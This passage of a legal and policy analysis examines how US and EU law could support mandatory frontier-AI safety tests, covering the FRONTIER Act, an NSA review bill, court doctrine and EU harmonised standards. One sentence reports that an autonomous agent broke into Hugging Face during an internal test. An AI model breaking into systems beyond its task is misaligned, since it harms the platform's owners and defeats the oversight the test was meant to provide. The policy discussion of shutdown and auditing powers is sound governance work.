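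A pass mark would be harder to fit within the bill's rulemaking power, because the bill leaves the decision to release a model to the developer and requires only that the framework describe how the developer uses test results to make it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which a developer could cite against a rule that blocks a release after one failed test.

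The bill's drafting also leaves a gap in enforcement. According to the summary, frameworks must meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But the fine of up to $1 million a day applies to breaches of the section that lists what a framework must contain, and that section does not mention those requirements. A court might well read the provisions together, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

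#### Where it defers

Elsewhere the bill relies on existing professional practice. A developer's framework must explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods. A test becomes widely accepted only after many developers have adopted it, so this wording favours established methods over a better one that two companies have just started to use. The EU's "state of the art" wording tends to favour the better method, even if few companies use it. Developers would also choose their own risk thresholds, and the annual auditors would follow "generally accepted" auditing methods, although few such methods exist yet for AI.

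Under the provisions on licensed verifiers, an applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding every element of this plan adequate, and must revoke it if the methods become obsolete. An official who thought 50 requests too few could therefore refuse to license a verifier that planned to run 50, without prescribing 299. Verifiers could keep experimenting, and one verifier's mistake would not spread to the others.

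It would also let developers seek out less demanding verifiers. A very large developer chooses its own verifier, so it could favour a licensed firm that runs 299 requests over one that runs 1,000. The bill would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning. That threat would have to be the main check on lax verifiers, because the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a press release carried by Capitol Releases.

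The Under Secretary would have more freedom over verifiers than over developers' frameworks. The bill calls for minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments, "taking into account" existing methods, so an official could consider a method and then reject it. The 299 hidden requests would fit best in these requirements, with the verifier running them. They would then apply only to very large developers, and not soon, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the first suitable one is licensed.

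#### Benefits against risks

Verifiers would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. The example rule instead sets a tolerated failure rate that doesn't depend on the model's benefits.

Suppose one model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. Another model is expected to bring $500 million in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe. It fails because its expected loss is $1 billion, even though it is ten times less likely to cause the catastrophe. That may be defensible as economics, but the benefits go largely to the developer and its customers,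 while strangers may suffer the catastrophe.

The definition also compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer can meet it without taking an extra precaution that would be worth its cost. Suppose the developer of the $50 billion model could halve the danger by spending $10 million, which would save $5 billion in expected losses. The benchmark would not require that spending, because the model already passes. Negligence law is stricter on this point, since liability usually depends on whether the defendant should have taken the extra precaution.

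Evaluators have no particular skill in forecasting a model's economic value, so they would probably rely on the developer's own forecast. A verifier could use the result of 299 hidden requests as evidence of risk, but a single failure could not settle whether the model passes, because a sufficiently valuable model might pass anyway.

A bad assessment also does not automatically lead to a penalty. The verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to define by regulation when a correction becomes mandatory.

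#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, but would first have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. A developer that applied within 10 days would get a hearing and a decision within another 30 days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a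 day, and wilful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison.

Anthropic would have been better off under this procedure in one important respect, because it would have known what it had to do to get its models back. But it might not have been able to go to court sooner. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, and the June episode lasted less than three weeks.

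The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would not necessarily prevent a repeat of the action taken in June. An official could call the danger serious but not catastrophic, or cite a different ground such as diversion, and then argue that the procedure was not required. By Anthropic's account of the flaws, the danger in June was far below the bill's threshold.

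The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding. The Secretary can therefore avoid the assessment by not publishing any. A better bill would require the Secretary to publish methods within a fixed time, with an exception for dangers that nobody had foreseen.

A rival bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured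 testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

#### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and records no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Trahan is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without a Republican co-author.

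In its largest change, the bill as introduced would stop states from placing new duties on developers in transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That would block a state from requiring an outside body to run the example rule as a condition of release. Trahan published a summary on 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

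Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but their 56 Senate seats are fewer than the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. A binding federal test in 2027 would therefore probably need Republican support.

### Who should run the tests

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying substantially modified versions. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with cyber, chemical, biological or radiological attacks. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*,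 the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

This would effectively be a licence, except that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency might miss it and let a dangerous model through, or rush its recommendations to meet it. The bill would also let the NSA depart from professional practice one model at a time, so developers would need published criteria to know what to expect.

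In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private, member-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. It has much more power than an ordinary trade association because firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, the SEC must approve most of its rules, and it can fine or expel members.

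All of these powers rest on statute. Without a statute, an AI industry body could write a demanding test, but a developer that failed it could resign and release its model anyway. A draft executive order has stalled, and no order could make membership compulsory without a statute. Congress would have to allow only members to release frontier models, and appoint an agency to supervise the body. Officials could then override professional practice by refusing to approve a weak rule, though the body would still write the first draft.

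People have some reason to doubt the independence of an industry-funded body, given how auditors policed themselves before Enron. But whether a developer can withhold the money matters more than where it comes from. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would pay registration fees that they could not withhold to protest a rule. They would hire their own verifiers, however, and could probably replace a strict one. A FINRA-style body with compulsory fees might therefore be more independent of any single developer than a verifier competing for that developer's business, but more exposed to the wishes of developers as a group.

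Government testers do not need the developers' money, but they answer to a president who may be quarrelling with one of the companies, as the June episode showed. Their advantage is access to secrets. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Outside testers may gain capacity if a law creates steady demand for verifiers. The point about clearances is harder to answer, because testing whether a model helps with a real weapon or a secret software flaw may reveal information the government wants to protect.

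The FRONTIER Act would entitle verifiers to access a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, but not the government's classified knowledge of attackers. The NSA has that knowledge, and Gottheimer's bill would give it the models. Congress could combine the two approaches by leaving most tests to licensed verifiers and reserving the classified ones for the NSA. It would then have to decide whose result prevails when a verifier clears a model that the NSA wants to stop, and how a developer could contest a failure on a test it isn't allowed to see.

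## How American courts review a technical standard

Suppose Congress lets a federal agency set minimum requirements for AI safety tests, and the agency adopts the example rule. A developer whose model fails one of the 299 hidden requests then sues the agency. In judicial review, the court decides only whether the agency was entitled to choose 299, whereas in a negligence case, like those about tugboats and glaucoma, it would decide for itself how much care was enough. The court judges the rule on the evidence the agency had and the reasons it published at the time, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend the rule with a better argument they think of later.

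The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs most of these cases. Judges ask whether Congress gave the agency the power, whether the agency used that power itself, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether its reasons make sense. A court can set aside a rule on any of these grounds, even if the test is a good one.

### Whether Congress gave the power

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges preferred another. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, including when the subject is technical. They may still give weight to the agency's view, especially if it dates from about when the law passed, has stayed the same since,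 or rests on facts the agency knows well.

Congress can still hand a decision to an agency. For example, Roberts wrote that a statute may tell the agency to define a term, let it fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then works out the limits of that power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

The wording of an AI statute therefore matters a great deal. If Congress told the agency to set "the number of test requests and the pass mark", a developer would have little to argue about. If it only required developers to test "adequately" and gave the agency general power to make rules, a judge would have to decide whether that power extends to a government-written test that can stop a release. The agency's knowledge of machine learning would not settle that question, but it would count for much more on a question of evidence,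 such as whether 299 requests catch more bad models than 50.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*, the decision is likely to matter more in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court, which had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Lower courts would be the first to hear a challenge to an AI testing rule.

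Agencies also face the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) supports government approval of advanced models before release, but concludes that this doctrine will require new legislation. That seems right for any attempt to base the example rule on an old statute about trade or product safety. A new AI law would remove most of the difficulty. But if it authorised only requirements for developers' safety frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would, a developer could argue that Congress must expressly grant the power to block a leading product.

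### How much a private body may decide

Courts are more suspicious when a private body holds the power, particularly one that competes with the companies it regulates. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, in agreement with miners' representatives, fix wages and hours for the rest of the industry. A law that bound an AI developer to a test written by three leading competitors would invite the same objection.

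An agency can have a private body do much of its work if the agency stays in charge. American telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and a private company calculates the figures behind the rate they pay. The law firm Venable (2025) explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can review and revise those calculations before the rate takes effect. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents argued that Congress had given the commission too much power and that the commission had given the company too much. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments six to three, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025).

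The timing of the agency's review can also decide a case. FINRA, the private regulator of American securities brokers, tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, held that FINRA could not expel the firm until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) explains that the order was a preliminary injunction, based on Alpine's likelihood of winning. Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review* calls the ruling narrow because the court did not decide whether FINRA has too much power overall.

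Even a narrow ruling on timing bears on AI testing. A private laboratory could run the 299 requests and grade the answers. But if its verdict blocked a release immediately and the agency reviewed it only three months later, the developer could argue that it was in Alpine's position. The agency would be safer treating the verdict as a recommendation and confirming or rejecting it within, say, ten days.

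An agency that incorporates a private testing standard by reference should cite a dated edition. If its rule required "the current version", the standards body could change the law by revising the standard.

### Notice, evidence and disguised rules

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot make agencies follow procedures beyond the usual notice and comment unless a statute requires them. But judges do require agencies to let people comment on the evidence. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit objected when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission limits for cement plants without disclosing the details of the supporting tests in time for comment. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the same court held that the FCC could not rely on staff studies while blacking out parts of them.

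This makes the hidden question set the example rule's hardest procedural problem. The agency can reasonably keep future requests secret, since publishing them would ruin the test. But if it defends the rule by reporting that several models passed 50 requests their developers chose and then failed on the hidden set, those hidden requests become part of the evidence, and developers will want to check whether the failures were real.

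The agency could avoid most of the conflict by running that comparison on an older set of requests, then retiring the set and publishing it with the models' answers. It could show the most dangerous requests to security-cleared experts acting for developers. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for an AI test, so the agency should disclose as much as it safely can.

Late disclosure of technical data does not always invalidate a standard. In the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers complained that the regulator had been slow to file research reports about airbags. The court said that technical data the agency relied on belongs in the record, but it found that the delay had not harmed the companies, because several had commented on the material before the final notice.

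Officials might prefer to issue the 299 requests as guidance, which needs no comment period. Judge Posner rejected a similar shortcut in *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996). A regulation required animal enclosures to be strong enough to contain the animals, and an internal memo told inspectors that dangerous animals needed an eight-foot fence. A dealer in lions and tigers had a six-foot fence. Posner held that nobody could derive the number eight by interpreting the regulation, so the agency had to go through notice and comment to impose it. The same reasoning would apply to deriving the number 299 from the words "adequate testing".

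A court can set aside a document that an agency calls voluntary if officials treat it as binding, as the D.C. Circuit did with EPA guidance on monitoring emissions in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000). Informal pressure is harder to challenge. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June 2026, there was no published document for a court to set aside.

Developers may also accuse officials of prejudging a standard. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a limit on lead in workplace air. Five days before the Labor Secretary signed the final standard, the official in charge, Eula Bingham, told a union conference that complaints about the inflationary cost of safety rules were "phony". She had already approved the final text. The judges thought the speech unwise but found nothing illegal in the procedure. A developer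 would have better evidence of bias if an official attacked it publicly while the rule was still open.

### What counts as a good enough reason

The leading case on the reasons an agency must give arose from the same airbag rule. By the early 1980s, carmakers could comply with either airbags or automatic seat belts, and nearly all planned to install belts that passengers could easily detach. The regulator decided the rule would do little good and cancelled it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags. An agency has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. It will lose if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that the evidence contradicts.

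The example rule also has an obvious alternative, the test of 473 requests with one failure allowed, which supports the same claim and holds back far fewer good models. An agency that never discussed this option would be in much the same position as the regulator that overlooked airbags. It could still insist on no failures if it explained why. *State Farm* also applies to loosening a rule, so a later administration that wanted to return to 50 requests would need to give reasons.

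Courts defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when licensing reactors, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The commission had admitted the uncertainty and pointed to cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculations. The Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science.

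Nobody knows what share of frontier models have dangerously weak safeguards. Under *Baltimore Gas*, an agency could adopt one in ten as a working figure if it explained where the figure came from and showed how the case for the rule would change if the share were one in 100. The agency would weaken its position if it presented the guess as a finding. A new AI office with few technical staff would have a weaker claim to special expertise than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had.

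Two recent decisions seem to disagree about how closely judges should examine an agency's technical reasoning. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned a plan to cut smog-forming pollution in 23 states. The EPA had assumed in its cost calculations that all 23 would take part, and some commenters asked whether the plan would still make sense if states dropped out. Other court rulings soon removed twelve states, at least temporarily. Five justices suspended the plan because the EPA had not given a reasoned answer to the commenters' question. Justice Barrett and three others dissented, partly because they thought the commenters had hardly raised the point.

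A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to stop micromanaging environmental studies and to give agencies substantial deference on how far those studies should go. It reversed, without dissent, an appeals court that had faulted the review of an 88-mile railway in Utah for including too little about the oil drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

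The cases can be reconciled because the EPA had left a question unanswered, while the railway's regulator had written a very long study and its opponents wanted more. *Seven County* also involved a law that requires a study but doesn't dictate the decision. An agency can therefore expect courts to be more tolerant of a brief answer than of no answer.

Under the example rule, if markers wrongly call one safe answer in 500 a failure, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still fail the 299-request test about 45% of the time. If a developer put that calculation in a comment and the agency didn't respond, the agency would give the court the same reason to intervene that the EPA did.

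### When a standard goes beyond professional practice

Courts have repeatedly accepted that a regulator may demand more than an industry does. The challenges that succeeded attacked the evidence or the test.

#### A finding of significant risk

Benzene is a solvent that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, cut the permitted level in air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing substance is known to be safe, so exposure should be as low as feasible. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. In the main opinion, Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not presented a significant risk. OSHA had said only that the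 benefits of the new limit were "likely" to be "appreciable".

Stevens did not require OSHA to calculate the risk precisely. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance. He also allowed cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. Industry witnesses had estimated at most two deaths among about 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that upper estimate comes to about one death per 2,000 workers, or half the one-in-a-thousand risk. OSHA might therefore have won if it had found the risk significant and defended that finding.

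Justice Powell joined most of the main opinion but, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, would also have required costs to be reasonably related to benefits. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote against the standard, did not join the main opinion and thought Congress had given the agency too little direction. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that the workplace safety law does not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits for such standards.

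By the same reasoning, an agency could not defend the example rule by saying that any chance of helping a terrorist is too high. It would have to estimate how many bad models pass a 50-request test and what harm they might do. The significant-risk requirement comes from the workplace safety law, so an AI statute could set a different threshold. But a court reviewing the agency's reasons under the APA would still expect some explanation of the risk. The Benzene opinion also noted that OSHA could monitor workers exposed below the limit and tighten the limit if its assumptions proved wrong. An AI agency could likewise collect better evidence by running the hidden test, without penalties, on models that the rule does not yet cover.

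#### Demanding more than the industry has achieved

Professional opinion on the right limit for airborne lead had changed several times before the Steelworkers case. According to the D.C. Circuit, experts once agreed on 500 micrograms per cubic metre. A professional body later recommended 200 and then 150. OSHA adopted 200 in 1971, proposed 100 in 1975 and settled on 50 in 1978. It gave employers up to ten years to meet that last limit through better equipment and working methods.

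The court upheld most of the standard. OSHA had to show that somebody had at least conceived of technology likely to meet the limit, and that a typical firm could meet it in most of its operations by the deadline. It did not have to show that companies already met the limit. OSHA could impose costs that would ruin some marginal firms, but not costs that would threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure.

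OSHA had to show this for each industry separately. For lead smelters, it identified specific technologies. For foundries working with metals other than iron, it relied on a witness who had offered no opinion on whether exhaust systems could meet even a looser limit. The court sent the standard back for further work on the industries where the evidence was this weak. OSHA (1981) records that the agency had been allowed to enforce the exposure limit since March 1979, while the duty to install new equipment was on hold. Six industries were still contesting the agency's new findings when the D.C. Circuit (1991) ruled again, eleven years after its first decision.

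Most AI models would be obsolete long before such a case ended. The agency should therefore put the duty to run and report the test into effect first, and the power to stop a release later. If a court suspended that power, the tests could continue to produce evidence.

To defend the example rule under the feasibility test, the agency would also have to show that a typical developer could reduce failures to about one in 5,800 requests by the deadline, perhaps by measuring the best existing safeguards. It would need separate evidence for developers that publish their models' weights, because those developers cannot rely on filters running on their own servers. If only the two richest companies could pass, the others would argue that the rule threatened the industry's competitive structure.

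#### A test that gives the same answer twice

In the Chrysler case, the Sixth Circuit rejected the carmakers' argument that the regulator could require only technology that was ready to install. Congress wanted to push the industry to invent safer cars, and a House committee had refused to let manufacturers tie the standards to their own pace of innovation. A safety standard could therefore go well beyond established practice.

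The regulator lost on the issue of the test dummy. The law required standards "stated in objective terms", but the dummy's specification allowed the neck to be stiff or flexible, which changed the forces measured on the head. It also allowed the chest and head to vary. The regulator had taken the specification from a professional body, the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose own committee had said that it was a guide for research and not a rigid set of requirements.

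The regulator promised to overlook failures caused by differences between dummies. The judges replied that officials would have to judge for themselves what had caused a failure. They struck out the paragraph about the dummy and kept most of the rest, but postponed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after the regulator had specified a better dummy. Judge Miller dissented on this point, arguing that "objective" meant only "measurable" and that the government could make the industry help develop the test.

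The majority defined an objective test as one that gives identical results under identical conditions and relies on instruments, not human opinion. The example rule would have difficulty meeting either requirement. If the agency twice tested a model that fails on 0.1% of requests, using fresh requests each time, the two verdicts would differ about 38% of the time. Reusing requests would reduce the disagreement, but a language model can answer the same question differently on each try. Somebody also has to judge whether an answer gives harmful help.

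The judges also worried that a manufacturer could not be sure its own results would match the government's. The hidden set creates the same problem. The agency could reduce it by publishing a practice set drawn in the same way, with evidence that practice scores predict scores on the hidden set. It should also fix the model version and settings, publish the marking guide, and measure how often independent markers agree. Even if an AI statute does not contain the word "objective", a court could find it arbitrary to stop a product because of a result that nobody can reproduce.

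#### A separate case for each limit

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual toxic substances and was falling far behind, so it decided to set limits for 428 at once. It chose substances for which the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, had recommended new or stricter limits, and about 90% of OSHA's final limits matched that body's. Industry groups sued because they thought the process had been unfair and the evidence thin, and unions sued because they thought the limits were too weak.

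In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole standard. The court held that OSHA could combine many substances in one rule, use the professional body's list to choose them, and treat the body's recommendations as expert evidence. But OSHA had to apply the statute's own criteria and justify each limit separately.

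OSHA could not justify most of its limits to the court. The limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on one animal study that had found almost no effects at several times the permitted level. For aluminium welding fumes, OSHA cited no studies. It said it had added safety margins where the science was uncertain, but did not explain how it chose them. It estimated that the whole package would prevent 683 deaths a year, but the court could not determine from that total whether any particular limit was needed.

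OSHA had also averaged costs across industry groups that were too broad. For a dry-cleaning solvent, it compared the cost to dry cleaners with the sales and profits of all personal services, including barbers and funeral homes. The industry claimed the true burden was more than ten times OSHA's estimate.

NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a training page, says that OSHA went back to enforcing the older "transitional" limits in March 1993. Most of these dated from 1971. Workers lost even the newer limits that might have survived a separate challenge, because OSHA had defended all 428 in the same way.

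Copying professional practice therefore does not excuse an agency from giving reasons. If a regulator made the 50-request test compulsory, it would have to explain why 50 was enough. In the example rule, the figure of 299 requests follows arithmetically from a tolerance of 1%, but the agency would still have to justify the 1%. The right tolerance may differ between nerve agents and phishing emails, so the agency should make a finding for each kind of misuse. It should also calculate the cost for a company with one product, instead of averaging it over the technology industry.

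### Free-speech objections

A developer could also argue that the government is licensing speech. Under the First Amendment, courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing without an official's approval. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also think it protects text that people use a model to produce, but doesn't give the model itself speech rights.

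Mark and Scher base their view of weights partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about whether a mathematician needed a government licence to publish encryption software. They read the Ninth Circuit as holding that object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is not speech, but the ruling did not go that far. In 1999 a panel of the court sided with Bernstein on source code, which programmers read and write, and left the question of object code open. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling. Mark and Scher may still be right, since weights resemble object code in being unreadable to people.

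Courts could uphold a testing rule even if a model is speech. Mark and Scher distinguish an ordinary licensing procedure from a ban on publishing particular information, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They would treat approval of models as licensing and the classification of AI research as a ban. Courts have accepted some licensing of speech when officials must decide quickly and the applicant can get a prompt court ruling, safeguards the Supreme Court set out for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A cautious agency would therefore set a deadline for grading its tests and let a developer challenge a failed test within days.

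Requests for working instructions to make a nerve agent test whether a model will help with a crime. If officials added requests for political misinformation or insults to the president, the developer could say that the government was punishing opinions. Outsiders could not easily rule this out if the requests were hidden, which is another reason to let an independent reviewer inspect them.

### Emergency and national-security orders

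The ordinary rules of review are weaker when the government claims an emergency. An agency can skip the comment period for good cause, though courts read that exception narrowly. Some statutes contain much broader exemptions. The Export Control Reform Act, the most likely basis for the June 2026 order against Anthropic, exempts functions carried out under it from the APA's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review.

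A developer could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went plainly beyond the statute. The second argument is hard to win when Congress has barred ordinary judicial review, as the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Judges also tend to accept the government's predictions about foreign threats. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and still upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market.

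Courts that defer to the government's judgment about danger still do not let it claim powers that the law does not give it. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs, although it allowed him to "regulate" imports. A court could be equally sceptical of a claim that an export law covers foreigners' use of a chatbot on an American server.

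Courts also limit what the government can keep secret. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. By analogy, a developer that failed a classified test could expect to learn at least the kind of misuse involved, the number of attempts and the reason the marker called the answer harmful.

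No American court has ruled on a mandatory safety test for frontier AI, because no agency has imposed one. The June order might have led to the first ruling, but Anthropic and the government settled within weeks. The closest litigation is over the Defense Department's separate decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked that decision, finding it likely that the government was punishing the company for its public statements. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a related order. These rulings concern retaliation and procurement, so they don't settle what test a regulator may require, but they show that officials' public remarks about a developer can be used as evidence.

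### The record for the example rule

The agency needs most of the evidence before it publishes its proposal, so that developers can comment on it. The table lists the evidence needed for each part of the example rule.

| Part of the rule | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| **Legal power** | The exact words that authorise a sample size, a pass mark and a hold on release |
| **Replacing 50 requests** | A dated survey of what developers do, and results from running both tests on the same models |
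| **The 1% tolerance** | A finding of risk for each kind of misuse, with the assumptions stated and varied |
| **No failures allowed** | The expected number of false holds, and reasons for rejecting 473 requests with one failure and for refusing retakes |
| **The hidden set** | The method of writing and sampling requests, a published practice set, and an independent review of the hidden one |
| **Marking** | The marking guide, the rate of disagreement between markers, and a quick appeal |
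| **Feasibility** | The best failure rates achieved so far, and the cost to large, small and open-weight developers |
| **Private testers** | The agency's power to confirm or overturn a result before it takes effect |

The final rule should then answer each serious comment, including the one about marking errors. It should also explain which parts could survive without the others. The EPA's smog plan included a clause to keep it going if some states left, but the Supreme Court majority wanted to know why the smaller plan would still make sense. The AI rule should likewise explain whether 299 requests written by the developer would still be worth requiring if a court struck out the hidden set. The agency issuing the rule could answer this by testing the same models with 299 such requests and publishing how many bad models that version catches.

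## How the European Union replaces industry standards and how its courts review them

An American agency that wanted the hypothetical rule of 299 hidden requests would write the rule, publish it and defend it in court. The European Union divides that work. Legislators set broad requirements in the AI Act, private standards bodies write the detailed technical standards, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to give those standards legal effect. The Commission may write the technical details itself only when the standards bodies fail to deliver what it asked for. In early 2026 the standards bodies were badly late, but the Commission still had no plans to do so.

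### How a private standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the details to harmonised standards. The AI Act normally does the same for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices.

The Commission begins with a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It sent its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act had passed, and a revised one in 2025. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts, interested parties comment on them in a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote. The Commission then assesses the finished standard and, if it approves, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard is presumed to conform with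 the requirements the standard covers.

The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials can attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers. The Commission said it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law but cannot rewrite the technical content. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

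The officials used a checklist that calls for reproducible tests and wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The example rule would have trouble meeting these requirements, as it would in an American court, because its markers may disagree.

The Commission has already decided that one piece of established professional practice, the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, cannot satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system. "Risk" means something different in the standard than in the Act, and their management systems have different aims. The Commission left it to CEN and CENELEC to write a replacement.

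The result was EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented in July. The Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, more than three years after the first request. It was the first AI standard the Commission cited. A provider that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains.

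EN 18286 covers how a company governs, documents and controls the development of its AI. Following it gives no presumption that a particular system is accurate or hard to attack, because those requirements are in Article 15. A company could follow the standard and still test its system badly, as long as it organised and recorded the testing properly. CEN-CENELEC's statement that the standard "changes everything" is therefore too strong.

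A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. By restricting it, the Commission can override the part of the standard that falls short without replacing the rest.

### Article 41, condition by condition

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical specifications of its own. Two conditions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 41*, must both hold. The first is that the Commission has asked for a harmonised standard and one of these things has happened:

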